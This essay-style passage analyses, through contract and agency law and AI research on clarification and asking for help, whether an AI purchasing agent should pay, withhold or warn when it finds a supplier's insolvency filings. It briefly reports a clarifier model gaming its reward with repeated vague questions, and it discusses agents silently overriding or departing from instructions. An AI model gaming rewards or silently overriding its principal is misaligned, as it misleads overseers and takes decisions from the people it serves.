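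The company that supplies the agent has a somewhat better argument. Suppose it buys expensive credit data and sells access to it as an extra. It might stop buying the data if it had to give every customer access for free. This justifies charging for the data, which the company can do openly before the customer chooses a plan, but it doesn't justify letting an agent read the data, see that a supplier is failing, and send the customer's money anyway. Under a separate rule in Section 161, people in a relationship of trust and confidence are also entitled to know the relevant facts, however much the other party paid to find them.

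The firm could still use Kronman's defense against outsiders. If its agent discovered through careful research that a part was about to become scarce, the agent could stock up on it without telling the sellers about the shortage, as long as it didn't mislead them.

### Making silence expensive

Courts can also encourage people to speak without imposing a duty to do so. In *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), a broken crankshaft had stopped a mill, and a carrier was late in delivering the shaft to the engineers who needed it as a pattern for a new one. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the profits lost during the delay. Under the *Hadley* rule, a party who breaks a contract owes only for losses it could have foreseen when making the contract.

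Eric Posner (1997), in *Contract Remedies*, thinks that when courts call a loss unforeseeable, they are best understood as saying that it was far above average. He observes that a carrier can easily foresee that some customers will lose much more than others from a delay.

Suppose a late delivery costs most mills $100, but costs a mill with no spare shaft $10,000. If carriers had to pay every loss in full, the second mill would have no reason to mention that it had no spare, because it would get its $10,000 either way. The carrier couldn't tell the mills apart, so it would take moderate care with every shaft and charge everyone a moderate price. The urgent shaft would get too little care, and the ordinary mills would pay for care they didn't need. Under *Hadley*, the second mill has to tell the carrier it has no spare to be sure of full compensation. The carrier can then charge it more and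 take proper care with its shaft.

Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner turned this idea into a general theory in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989). A default rule applies unless the parties agree otherwise. Lawmakers usually try to choose the rule most parties would want, but Ayres and Gertner argue that they should sometimes choose a "penalty default", a rule that the better-informed party would dislike. That party then has to negotiate to avoid the rule, and reveals what it knows in the process.

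Posner doubts that the theory clearly supports *Hadley*. If carriers had to pay for losses in full, the ordinary mills could identify themselves by offering to accept limited compensation for a lower price. The carrier would then know that the other mills had more at stake. Which rule is cheaper depends on the number of mills of each kind and their negotiating costs, and nobody has shown that most mills are ordinary. Under *Hadley*, a mill might also not tell a carrier with few competitors that a delivery is urgent, because the carrier could raise its price.

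Both kinds of miller in this argument know how much a delay would cost them. A miller who has never thought about delay has nothing to reveal, whatever the default rule is. For the same reason, penalizing the buyer for not mentioning insolvency would produce no information. Ayres and Gertner's approach would instead put the penalty on the side that read the filings. For instance, the agent's provider could bear the loss from any serious risk that the agent found and didn't report, unless the contract said otherwise. The provider might respond by making the agent report every risk it found, however small, so the rule would need some threshold.

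### A European model for services

The Draft Common Frame of Reference (2009), a non-binding model code by European legal scholars, contains a much broader duty to warn than the English cases do. For services in general, it requires a provider to warn the client on becoming aware of a risk that the service will fail to achieve the result the client wants, damage the client's other interests, or cost more or take longer than the client reasonably expects. The duty applies before and after the parties make the contract.

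If the agent's work counted as a service, this would easily cover the prepayment, since the firm is paying for parts it may not get. Financial loss is enough, and the risk need not be obvious to everyone. The code presumes that the provider is aware of a risk if it should be obvious from the facts the provider already knows, so an agent that had opened the filings could hardly claim not to have noticed the danger. The provider doesn't have to investigate further during the work, so an agent that had never looked at the filings would usually be safe.

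The provider must also take reasonable steps to make sure the client understands the warning. Once it has done so, it can generally follow the client's directions without being liable for the result. A buyer who insisted on prepaying would therefore get their way, and the firm would bear the loss if the supplier failed.

A provider doesn't have to warn a client who already knows of the risk or could reasonably be expected to know of it. But the code doesn't let the provider assume this merely because the client is competent in the field. So the purchasing agent couldn't stay silent on the assumption that a professional buyer had already seen the filings.

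## Whether the principal's or the AI's foresight should count

In a contract, the foreseeability bar denies the promisor an excuse. Nobody in the prepayment example is seeking an excuse, so the bar would have to work differently there. Its closest equivalent would keep the instruction binding even though its premise had failed. The agent would have to pay the supplier despite the court filings, and if the supplier then collapsed, the firm couldn't complain that it never meant to pay a company in such trouble.

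Such a rule would have to specify whose foresight counts. A contract lawyer would look for the promisor, but an instruction to an AI agent has no obvious promisor.

### Why an AI fits neither party's place

The bar seems fair in a sale partly because the promisor both does the work and bears the loss if the work becomes too expensive. When a firm instructs an AI agent, the agent does the work but the firm loses the $100,000.

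The firm isn't much like a promisor either. It can withdraw the instruction at any time before the money goes out, so it doesn't need an excuse. It also doesn't resemble a promisee. Eastern Air Lines wanted its jet fuel at the contract price because Gulf would bear the loss, but if the firm insists on this payment, it risks only its own money.

Human agents have more at stake than software. In an example from *AI Agents and the Law*, a human agent with permission to spend $100 on a courier spends $150 and may have to pay the extra $50, but an AI agent would have nothing to pay it with. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a more drastic way, known from economics, to make an agent care about losses. The principal sells the whole project to the agent for a fixed sum, and the agent keeps whatever the project earns. This works only if the agent can afford the price and doesn't mind risk.

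The company that provides the AI agent is closer to a promisor, because it sets a price, writes terms and can pay compensation. But its staff have probably never heard of the parts supplier, so they foresaw nothing.

Imputation, which treats a principal as knowing what its agent knows, doesn't settle whose foresight should count. As Oxford Law Blogs (2025) restates the rule, it concerns the principal's dealings with third parties, not how the agent should read an instruction. DeMott also points out that courts generally don't apply it in reverse by treating an agent as knowing what only the principal knows.

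### Counting the principal's foresight

One answer is that the agent should consider only what the buyer could have had in mind. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. An instruction is evidence of what the principal wants.
2. Silence about a contingency adds to that evidence only if the principal might have mentioned it.
3. Principals who never thought of a contingency would have given the same instruction whether or not they would accept the risk.
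4. The agent therefore can't treat their silence as permission.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) defends a similar view of the reward functions that guide robots. In its example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward function leaves it out, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive into it.

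They assume that Alice is likely to choose a reward function if it produces good behavior in the situations she has in mind. In simplified form:

P(stated reward | true goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the resulting behavior)

The value here is how well the behavior serves Alice's true goal in those situations, and β measures how good she is at designing rewards. If there was no lava where she tested the robot, a goal of avoiding lava and a goal of ignoring it would produce the same behavior there, so her reward function doesn't help the robot choose between them. In simulations, a robot that reasoned this way and also avoided uncertain outcomes went around the lava, even when Alice had not given it a way to identify lava. The same caution would presumably make it avoid a harmless new surface.

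This supports the second and third steps well, at least for reward functions. Applying it to the buyer's instruction is harder because an AI can rarely know what its principal foresaw. Alice's robot has a description of the environment she designed for, but the purchasing agent has no record of what the buyer was thinking.

The agent can still work with probabilities. Imagine 1,000 buyers considering a prepayment like this one, of whom only 100 would go ahead if they knew the risk was 30%. Suppose nine in ten buyers, whatever their attitude to risk, already know about the filings. All 100 willing buyers give the instruction. Of the other 900, the 810 who know about the filings don't give it, but the 90 who don't know do. The agent receives 190 instructions, 90 of them (47%) from buyers who would have refused if they had known. So even if most buyers are well informed, an instruction to take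 a risk that few would knowingly accept is quite likely to come from a buyer who isn't.

Some evidence also suggests that AI models can fill gaps in a deal. For *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman removed a negotiated term from real contracts, usually one that dealt with a contingency, and asked practicing lawyers and AI models to predict it. The lawyers were right 59% of the time and the models 88%. The models were almost perfect on terms that were normal for the type of deal, but got only about 60% of the unusual ones right. A decision to support a failing supplier is unusual, so a model might well miss it. The experiment also doesn't show whether a model can tell an oversight from a decision, because the parties had thought about all of these terms and written them down.

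Another objection is that an agent could set instructions aside too freely. No buyer thinks of everything, so an agent that wanted to avoid a task could always find a contingency the buyer had missed. The reply is that although the agent can't treat the buyer's silence about a missed contingency as support for going ahead, that alone doesn't give it a reason to stop. Most missed contingencies wouldn't change the buyer's mind, and the instruction is still good evidence that the firm wants parts from this supplier.

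A principal can also limit how easily an agent departs from the default. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) models a principal who can't say which circumstances are likely, and so chooses the rule that minimizes its worst possible regret. In one application, a headquarters delegates to a manager who is better informed but prefers large investments. The best rule lets the manager choose the default or something from a range of much larger investments, but nothing in between, so a manager with only a slight reason to spend more has to stay with the default. By analogy, a firm might let its agent hold back a payment if the danger is serious, but not trim the payment to $95,000 because of a mild doubt. The analogy is loose, because an AI agent may be biased towards finishing tasks rather than towards spending money.

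Counting only the principal's foresight might also reward carelessness. In *United States v. Wegematic* (1966), which Wirtz discusses, a manufacturer sold the government a "truly revolutionary" computer that was still in development, and blamed engineering difficulties when it couldn't deliver. Judge Friendly refused to excuse it. He thought an excuse would let manufacturers gamble on unproven technology and make buyers pay only if the gamble succeeded. A careless buyer could gain in a similar way. If the supplier survived, the firm would keep the $20,000 saving. If the supplier failed, the firm would say it never approved the risk and charge the loss to the agent's provider.

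This is a good objection to letting the firm recover its loss automatically. But the agent should still read the instruction correctly, even if the firm deserves to lose the money.

### Counting the AI's foresight

There is no obvious published defense of judging an AI's instructions by the AI's own foresight, so the case for it has to come from contract law. Posner and Rosenfield argued that a loss should fall on whoever could avoid it or bear it at lower cost. An AI agent can read thousands of pages of court filings in minutes, while the buyer would need to spend a morning on them. If the agent can see the danger with so much less effort, it seems wasteful to consider only what the buyer noticed.

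An example from Wirtz fits this reasoning. In an 1887 Michigan case, a farmer sold a banker a cow named Rose the Second of Aberlone, which both believed was barren. She turned out to be fertile, and the court canceled the sale. Wirtz imagines that the cow had shown signs of pregnancy that any competent farmer would have recognized. He thinks the farmer should then have lost, even though the banker made the same mistake, because the farmer was responsible for using his greater knowledge of cattle.

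The farmer, however, owned the cow and would have suffered from selling her too cheaply. If the AI agent takes the promisor's place and the foreseeability bar applies in its original form, the agent must still make the payment because it foresaw the insolvency, even though no one else did. An agent that read more would foresee more failures and so have to carry out more bad instructions, all at the firm's expense.

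A defender could reply that this applies the bar where its purpose doesn't apply. The bar binds people who foresee a danger because they could have asked for a clause to cover it, and the closest an AI agent can come to that is asking a question. The agent's foresight should therefore create a duty to deal with the danger, and the provider could be responsible if the agent did nothing.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) considers an AI agent that is given $100,000 to invest and told to make a profit through online retail within months. The instruction doesn't specify a platform or which customers to target, so the agent has to use its own judgment. The paper also notes that agents sometimes depart from instructions because they see them from a different perspective, and it raises the question of whether an agent may ignore a preference it considers misguided.

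The buyer's instruction in the prepayment example is much more specific. If the agent's foresight gave it the power to cancel, the firm would lose control of a decision about its own money. An agent that can easily see a risk can't necessarily judge as easily whether the risk is worth taking, since the buyer may know more about the rest of the deal.

### Counting only what both assumed

Eisenberg (2010) restates his version of the shared-assumption test for contracts in *Impossibility, Impracticability, and Frustration*. Under this test, courts should normally grant relief if both parties tacitly treated some circumstance as certain, they were wrong, and the assumption would have justified relief if they had stated it. He doesn't apply the test to AI, but under an AI version of it, an instruction would lapse only if the principal and the AI had both taken the failed premise for granted.

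This approach is attractive because it stops either side from changing the instruction by relying on private beliefs. The agent couldn't drop a task because it had a theory about what the buyer must have assumed, and the buyer couldn't disown a bad decision by claiming afterwards to have assumed all would be well. If both took the supplier's survival for granted, probably nobody decided to take the risk. Even Wirtz, who wants to drop the requirement, accepts that an assumption two parties share is arguably more likely to be reasonable than one party's alone.

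But the result depends on when the agent learned of the danger. In the original example, the agent read the filings after it received the instruction. If neither side had insolvency in mind before then, they arguably shared the assumption, and the instruction lapses. If the agent had read the filings a week earlier while doing another job, it would not have shared the assumption, and the instruction would bind, even though the firm faces the same 30% risk.

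Checking whether the agent and the buyer share the assumption at the time of payment doesn't help. An agent that has discovered the danger no longer shares the buyer's assumption, so the test would release only agents that don't know about the danger, and they have no reason to ask for release.

It is also unclear what would count as an AI treating something as certain. The agent's logs might show that it never looked up the supplier, but they wouldn't show that it had assumed the supplier was safe. A system that can give a probability for almost anything may never treat any company's survival as certain.

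These problems might be tolerable if the requirement protected someone, as it does in the thallium example, where the manufacturer had looked ahead and chosen a supplier willing to promise a fixed price. But the AI agent has made no such bargain and loses nothing if the firm changes the instruction. A shared assumption can be useful evidence of what the firm wants, but there's little reason to require one.

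### Separating meaning from disclosure

The remaining possibility is that both kinds of foresight count, but for different purposes. The principal's foresight helps settle what the instruction means, because it determines how much the agent can infer from what the principal left unsaid, while the AI's foresight determines what it must disclose. Nobody seems to have proposed this combination for AI instructions in these terms, but published work supports each half.

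The closest legal authority is the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Holmes v. Cathcart* (1903). Helen Holmes, who lived in Buffalo, owned twelve houses in St. Paul and wanted to trade them for other property. According to her evidence, her agent, Alexander Cathcart, learned that the owner of a brick building would accept just two of the houses and $200 if she also took on the building's mortgage and back taxes. He told her the trade would take all twelve houses and $1,000. The other ten houses, worth at least $4,000, went to a company that put in about $1,200, including a $500 commission for Cathcart.

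The trial judge ruled against her because she had been willing to give up all twelve houses. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial, holding that her willingness was not decisive and that an agent doesn't necessarily do its full duty by carrying out specific instructions. It also relied on an earlier case about an agent who, after the owner had set the price, learned something that affected the property's value. If the agent knew that the owner had been unaware of the fact, and had reason to believe the owner would otherwise have asked for more, the agent had to tell the owner before selling.

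Under this rule, the owner's knowledge and the agent's knowledge both matter. The owner didn't know the new fact, so her price didn't take it into account. The agent does know it, and so has a duty to tell her. The owner, not the agent, then decides on any new price.

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes something similar for AI. A system treats the designer's reward function as reliable only for the environments the designer has considered so far. It proposes new environments, and the designer responds with another reward function that accounts for them. The system uses these responses to improve its estimate of what the designer wants. This happens during the system's design, but the purchasing agent could do much the same with a single contingency by showing the buyer the filings and asking whether the payment should still go ahead.

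Agency law doesn't completely separate the two questions. Under § 2.02 of the Restatement, in Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, the agent's knowledge affects what an instruction means as well as what the agent must disclose. But the agent's knowledge and the buyer's affect meaning in different ways. The filings show the agent that the instruction may conflict with the firm's aims. The buyer's foresight helps to show whether the firm has already resolved that conflict.

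The Minnesota rule also applies only if the agent knows that the principal was unaware, and the purchasing agent doesn't know this. The rule on consent in the American Law Institute's Restatement of Agency comes closer to what is needed, because the agent must disclose unless the principal has indicated otherwise. Under a rule like that, the agent could report what it found without working out whether the buyer had overlooked the filings, and a buyer who already knew would lose only a moment.

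A careless buyer still benefits from this arrangement, because the agent notices dangers for them. But the firm is paying partly for the agent to find those dangers, and the firm bears the loss if the buyer hears the warning and goes ahead.

The approach is less useful if the buyer can't answer in time, because the agent must then interpret the instruction while unsure what the buyer foresaw. The main advantage of separating the questions is that this uncertainty matters much less when the agent can report the problem and wait.

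### Variations on the prepayment

Small changes to the example make the differences clearer. The second column below uses the more plausible version of its test, in which foresight creates a duty rather than binding the agent to pay.

| | Principal's foresight | AI's foresight | Shared assumption | Separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | Silence doesn't approve the risk | Agent must deal with the risk | Depends on when the agent read the filings | Silence doesn't approve the risk, and the agent must report it |
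| The buyer is an insolvency lawyer | Silence counts for more | Agent must deal with the risk | Instruction probably stands | Silence counts for more, but the agent still reports |
| The buyer said "don't bother me with risks" | Buyer has accepted ordinary risks | Agent must deal with the risk anyway | Instruction probably stands | Agent reports only exceptional risks |
| The agent noticed only after paying | Agent read the instruction reasonably | Agent had no duty when it paid | Instruction lapsed, but too late | Agent must report now |
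| The agent should have noticed but didn't | Silence doesn't approve the risk, but the agent doesn't know of it | Provider may be responsible | Instruction lapsed despite the agent's carelessness | Agent can't report, but may have had a duty to look |

An insolvency lawyer knows that companies fail, but may not have read these filings, and someone who thinks the risk is 2% has not accepted a risk of 30%. The agent should give the lawyer's silence more weight but still mention what it found. One sentence is enough, since the lawyer knows what an insolvency petition is.

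A buyer who says "don't bother me with risks" knows there are risks and has chosen not to hear about them. Counting only the AI's foresight works badly here because the agent would then act on a subject the buyer has ruled out. But it is unclear how far the request goes. It plainly covers a late delivery, but the buyer may not have imagined a 30% chance of losing the whole payment. The buyer is also an employee, and the firm may want to know about the risks even if the buyer doesn't.

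If courts treated the agent's knowledge as the firm's, a buyer who asked for silence would be accepting a legal risk for the firm as well as a commercial one.

If the agent noticed only after paying, most of the tests don't help. Paying was a reasonable reading of the instruction at the time, and releasing the agent from an instruction it has already carried out achieves nothing. The duty to disclose still matters even after the payment, because the firm may be able to recall the transfer, ask for a guarantee or find another source of parts before it runs out.

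In the last variation, the agent never noticed the danger but should have. The shared-assumption test oddly releases the agent because both sides were equally ignorant. Wirtz would reject this result, as he did for the farmer who should have recognized a pregnant cow. Separating meaning from disclosure solves the problem only if the agent also has a duty to look, because it can't report a danger it hasn't found. That duty would depend on what the firm could reasonably expect the agent to check.

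Without such a duty, a provider might prefer to build an agent that never opens court records, so that there would be nothing to disclose. English courts have dealt with a similar problem in marine insurance, where a shipowner might suspect that a ship is unseaworthy and deliberately avoid finding out. They call this "blind-eye knowledge", which DeMott illustrates with the story of Admiral Nelson putting a telescope to his blind eye to avoid seeing a signal to retreat. The term wouldn't fit a provider that left out court records to save money and suspected nothing, but it might fit one that knew its agent often paid failing suppliers and removed the search to avoid having to warn anyone.

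## When an AI should speak up before acting

An agent that has read the court filings can send the money, hold it back without telling the buyer, or tell the buyer what it found and wait for an answer. A duty to disclose favors telling the buyer. But a firm may make thousands of payments a year, nearly all with some risk, and a buyer who had to answer a question about each one would gain little from using the agent.

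### What an answer is worth

Suppose the buyer may hold a bank guarantee that refunds the deposit if the supplier fails. The agent can't see the buyer's files and puts the chance of a guarantee at 30%. (Even a buyer who has never thought about insolvency might hold one, because the firm's standard contract could require it.)

With a guarantee, prepaying is worth $14,000 on average, since the firm has a 70% chance of saving $20,000 and otherwise gets its deposit back. Without one, it is worth minus $16,000, as before. The agent doesn't know whether the firm has a guarantee, so paying without asking is worth 0.3 × $14,000 − 0.7 × $16,000, or minus $7,000. Not paying is worth $0. If the agent asks first, the firm pays only when it has a guarantee, which is worth 0.3 × $14,000, or $4,200, minus the much smaller value of a few minutes of the buyer's time.

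This is a standard calculation of the value of information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to work from the 1950s and 1960s and treats an agent's decision to ask as a special case. A question has value only if some possible answer would change what the agent does. At a 5% chance of insolvency, prepaying is worth $19,000 with a guarantee and $14,000 without one, so the agent should pay either way and has no reason to ask about the guarantee. Without a guarantee, prepaying still breaks even at a one-in-six chance of insolvency.

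| Chance of insolvency | Pay, with guarantee | Pay, without guarantee | Pay without asking | Ask first, before its cost | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $19,000 | $14,000 | $15,500 | $15,500 | $0 |
| 10% | $18,000 | $8,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 | $0 |
| 20% | $16,000 | −$4,000 | $2,000 | $4,800 | $2,800 |
| 30% | $14,000 | −$16,000 | −$7,000 | $4,200 | $4,200 |
| 60% | $8,000 | −$52,000 | −$34,000 | $2,400 | $2,400 |

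The last column compares asking with the better of the two silent options. The gain from asking peaks at about $4,700 when the chance of insolvency is 22%, where paying without asking and holding back are equally good. Above 22%, the gain shrinks because even a guaranteed payment rarely brings the saving.

These figures depend on the agent's estimate of the risk, which could easily be wrong. Suppose the true chance of insolvency is 10%, but the agent estimates 30% after reading the filings. If the agent silently declines, the firm forgoes $11,000 on average and may never find out. If the agent asks only about the guarantee, it pays 30% of the time and the firm makes $5,400 on average. If it also shows the buyer the filings, the buyer may recognize the insolvency petition as a routine dispute over a late bill, and the firm can make the full $11,000.

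An agent that underestimates the risk does more damage. If it believes the chance is 10% when it is 30%, it sees no value in asking and pays, which leaves the firm $11,200 worse off on average than asking would have. So an agent that doubts its estimate should ask somewhat more often than the estimate alone would justify.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation includes the buyer only as a source of one fact, but the buyer also has the right to decide, and the agent has no figure for how much the firm might value keeping the supplier in business. That right matters even when the risk is low, because many firms would want to know about a 5% chance of losing $100,000 even if paying is better on average. The agent can tell them in one sentence without asking a question.

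The calculation also overstates the value of declining silently. It assigns a value of zero to holding the money back, which is correct only if nothing else changes. But a buyer who believes the payment went out won't look for another supplier and may discover the problem only when the parts fail to arrive. Telling the buyer that the payment is on hold is hardly more trouble than asking, so there is very little reason to decline silently when the buyer is reachable.

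Averages can also hide irreversible harm. In an average, a $100,000 loss counts five times as much as a $20,000 saving, which may be about right for a large manufacturer. But a firm with $90,000 in the bank might not survive the loss to benefit from later savings. Small risks of ruin also build up. If an agent takes a 1% chance of bankrupting the firm on each of 100 independent occasions, the firm has a 37% chance of surviving them all.

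Besides taking a few minutes each, questions about trivial risks can make an agent's important questions useless, because people who receive too many questions stop reading them. Suppose the buyer approves half of the agent's questions without looking. Asking is then worth half of $4,200 minus half of $7,000, or −$1,400, so the firm would do better if the agent held the money back. In this example, asking beats holding back only if the buyer reads more than five questions in eight.

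Sometimes an agent can't reach its principal before a deadline. Paying then loses $7,000 on average and waiting loses nothing, so the agent should normally hold the money. But if going without the parts would stop the firm's production line and cost it $50,000, paying becomes the better gamble. Firms can prepare for an unreachable principal by naming a second contact or by setting an amount above which payments always wait.

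### Rewarding questions for what they reveal

Developers can't work out a table like the one above for every instruction, so recent designs use simpler signals to decide when to ask. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) train a small language model, the clarifier, to ask questions on behalf of a larger agent. They use simulated customer-service tasks in which the customer's opening request leaves out details.

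Each time the agent uses a tool, such as an order lookup, the clarifier reads the conversation so far and either asks one question or stays quiet. Another model plays the customer and answers. The clarifier's model then measures how probable it finds the text of the customer's true goal, which the researchers know, before and after the exchange. The reward is the difference:

reward = (1/L) × [log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)]

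L is the length of the goal in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. In theory, the best question is the one expected to most reduce the model's uncertainty about the goal, measured as entropy. Finding that question would require considering every possible goal and answer, so Deng and colleagues use this reward as an approximation, with a score of zero for staying quiet.

In one of their examples, a customer wants to swap black sneakers for gray leather ones. Asking how the customer wants to pay gets the agent a gift card number it needs and scores 0.65, while asking the customer to confirm the swap reveals nothing new and scores −0.05. In early experiments, the clarifier learned to keep asking whether the customer had anything to add, because the simulated customer revealed a little more each time. The researchers fixed this with a stricter simulated customer that answers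 vague questions with "No, that's all."

Across five agents, the trained clarifier raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3%. It asked 1.2 questions per task and added only 0.3 steps overall. Success rates were low partly because the agents were much weaker than today's best models. For one agent, the clarifier raised success from 15.4% to 17.8%, close to the 18% the agent reached when given every detail at the start. This suggests that the clarifier recovered most of the missing details and that the agent's other mistakes were the larger problem.

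The method is much less suited to a premise the user never considered. Its derivation assumes the user's intent is fixed before the question, which is reasonable for a customer who has a gift card and forgot to mention it. But if the buyer's recorded goal is to prepay the supplier and a question about insolvency makes the buyer cancel the payment, the recorded goal becomes less probable and the clarifier loses reward for a useful warning. Researchers could instead record what each buyer would want after seeing the filings, but they would have to work out in advance which premises might fail.

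Information gain also doesn't depend on the stakes. When the chance of insolvency is 30%, whether the firm should pay depends on the guarantee, and asking about the guarantee removes 0.88 bits of uncertainty. Asking would remove just as much uncertainty for a $100 order on the same terms, but the answer would be worth $4.20 instead of $4,200.

### Separating a vague request from a difficult task

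An agent may be unsure because the task is hard or because the request is vague, and a single confidence score doesn't show which. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, prompts the agent to report two numbers at every step. Action confidence, c, is the agent's estimate of how likely its next action is to help complete the task. Request uncertainty, u, is its estimate of how much the user has left unspecified. u is 0 if the request specifies every relevant choice, 0.5 if the user probably has a preference they didn't state, and 1 if critical details are missing.

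The agent reports u before it chooses an action, and then follows a simple rule:

ask if u ≥ 0.5; otherwise carry out the chosen action

Matsnev tested this on online shopping and simulated household chores, after removing details from half of the requests, so that one household instruction became "put a mug somewhere". The measure was F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the agent catches most of the vague requests and seldom questions clear ones. Averaged over five language models, F1 on the household tasks was 0.68, 73% higher than for agents that reported a single confidence score. On the shopping tasks it was only about 0.46. One model, GPT-5.1, asked about just a tenth of the vague shopping requests.

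The extra self-assessment seems to lower task success. The average across all the tests fell from 28.6% with the single score to 27.0% with two. With GPT-5.1, success on simulated websites fell from 32.1% to 19.2%, although it rose slightly on household tasks. Matsnev found that agents sometimes used so much of their reasoning to judge whether a request was vague that they gave little thought to the next action. The agents were also overconfident. GPT-5.1's stated confidence exceeded its actual success rate in every test.

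The buyer's instruction would probably pass both checks. It names the supplier, the amount and the purpose, so u should be close to 0 even if the instruction rests on a false premise. Action confidence could also be high, because sending the money completes the task as the buyer described it. The tests use the same narrow idea of uncertainty. In them, an agent that asks receives the original, complete request, but a buyer who is unaware of the problem has no such request to give.

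A developer could add a third number for the chance that the instruction rests on a false assumption. The agent might then catch the insolvency if it had already read the filings. But Matsnev's results suggest that a third number could reduce task success further, and an overconfident agent might set it too low.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, start from irreversible harm. Most learning algorithms try different actions and see what works, which is unacceptable if one mistake can ruin everything. In their model, an agent makes a series of T decisions and can ask a mentor what to do at any point. Each decision has a payoff between 0 and 1, the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The agent tries to maximize the product of the payoffs, which is its chance of getting through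 all T decisions safely:

chance of safety = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of safety minus the agent's. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life people can observe whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

The first result, a negative one, is that in the worst case, an agent that asks about a shrinking share of its decisions has regret that approaches 1 as T grows. It is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, and advice about one doesn't help in the others. An agent that seldom asks gets no advice about most regions, so it has to guess in them.

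The positive result also assumes that the mentor's way of choosing actions is simple enough for an ordinary learning algorithm to learn, and that advice carries over between similar situations. For example, a treatment that is safe for a patient with a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is probably safe for a similar patient with a 3.1 mm spot. Using the mentor's advice from situation x′ in situation x must change the payoff by at most L × distance(x, x′), where L is a constant.

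The agent runs a standard learning algorithm that proposes an action, and occasionally asks for advice at random. Before acting, it compares the current situation with earlier ones in which the mentor recommended the same action, and asks for help if

distance to the nearest such situation > ε^(1/n)

Here n is the number of features that describe a situation, and ε sets how readily the agent asks. The learning algorithm limits how often the agent differs from the mentor, and the distance rule limits how dangerous each difference can be. With a suitable ε, total regret and the share of decisions on which the agent asks both fall towards zero as T grows.

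Regret and the rate of questions may fall very slowly. For T decisions with n relevant features, leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)), while the bound on the total number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Over a million decisions, this allows about 100,000 questions with one relevant feature and about 720,000 with ten, so the agent could still ask about most decisions. These are worst-case limits, and a real agent might need far fewer questions, but a purchasing decision has many more than ten features.

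A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extends the guarantee to agents that must also do their job well, in settings where one action can permanently change which situations come next. The paper gives the example of two untried actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. An agent can't learn which is which by experiment without risking the bad one. If the agent has a mentor and the same kind of similarity assumption holds, its average performance approaches the mentor's, and it asks for help less and less often.

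Of these three approaches, the distance rule has the best chance of catching a premise that nobody considered, because the agent only has to notice that the situation is unlike those it has advice about, without identifying what is wrong. An insolvency petition could make a prepayment look unfamiliar if the distance measure includes court records. If the measure covers only the supplier's name, the amount and the type of part, the payment will look like last year's and the agent will send it.

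Noticing that a situation is unfamiliar is also not enough to help the buyer. In the model, the agent asks what the mentor would do and then does it. A buyer who hasn't seen the filings would answer "pay". Because regret is measured against the mentor, the agent would have no regret even if the supplier failed. Plaut and colleagues recommend using a mentor who is almost always safe, but an unaware buyer isn't one, so the agent would still have to show the buyer the filings.

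### Raising a concern before the work starts

The best time to raise a doubt is usually before a step the agent can't undo. Suppose the buyer's instruction also covers canceling the firm's contract with its current supplier. If the agent cancels first, then reads the filings and stops, the firm has no supplier, which could be worse than finishing the job or never starting it. Gulati and colleagues describe the general pattern as a limit. The value of an answer can't exceed its value at the start multiplied by the share of the work that doesn't yet depend on it. In their experiments, clarifying the goal lost nearly all its value after the first tenth of a task.

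An agent can't always raise a concern at the start, because it may not find the filings until halfway through the task. It can still check the main assumptions early and pause before the transfer. Looking up an order or drafting a payment does little harm if the buyer then changes their mind.

Model developers publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. OpenAI released the current version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says that models need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address" while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. This applies to silent premises, which instructions leave unstated.

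According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions, be truthful about what they know and are uncertain about, and strengthen people's ability to choose for themselves. A new subsection explains how context should inform a model's view of what people intend. Together these principles favor telling the buyer about the filings before paying, because an agent that paid silently would disregard a foreseeable loss and one that silently declined would take the choice away from the buyer.

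Principles this general don't settle how large a risk must be to justify an interruption. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thinks the update resembles the previous version and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they help little with difficult cases. A 30% chance of losing $100,000 is fairly obvious, but a 12% chance, with a buyer who has already answered six questions that morning, is closer to the difficult cases.

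Anthropic publishes a comparable document for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution*, which plays a crucial role in training and is the final authority on the character the company wants Claude to have. It is written for the general-access models, and some specialized models don't fully fit it, so a firm whose purchasing agent runs on a specialized model can't assume that all of it applies. Anthropic also warns that Claude's behavior may not always match the constitution's ideals, so a firm would need to test its agent to find out whether it will mention the filings.

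## How AI agents behave when a premise is doubtful

In most tests of whether agents speak up, researchers remove something from a complete request and record whether the agent asks for it. The user in these tests knows the answer and the agent doesn't, whereas in the prepayment case the agent has read the filings and the buyer hasn't. The buyer's instruction also has no obvious gap to ask about. The tests still show how readily agents stop to consult someone, and a few recent ones include false premises.

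### Requests with a detail removed

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with long tasks in office work, code repair and online tool use, all of which agents could already do at least in part. A language model picked details that seemed important and hard to guess, such as which file to use, and the researchers deleted one or two from each request. Agents reliably worked out what was missing in 70 of the 285 incomplete versions. In the others, they either always failed or got varying results.

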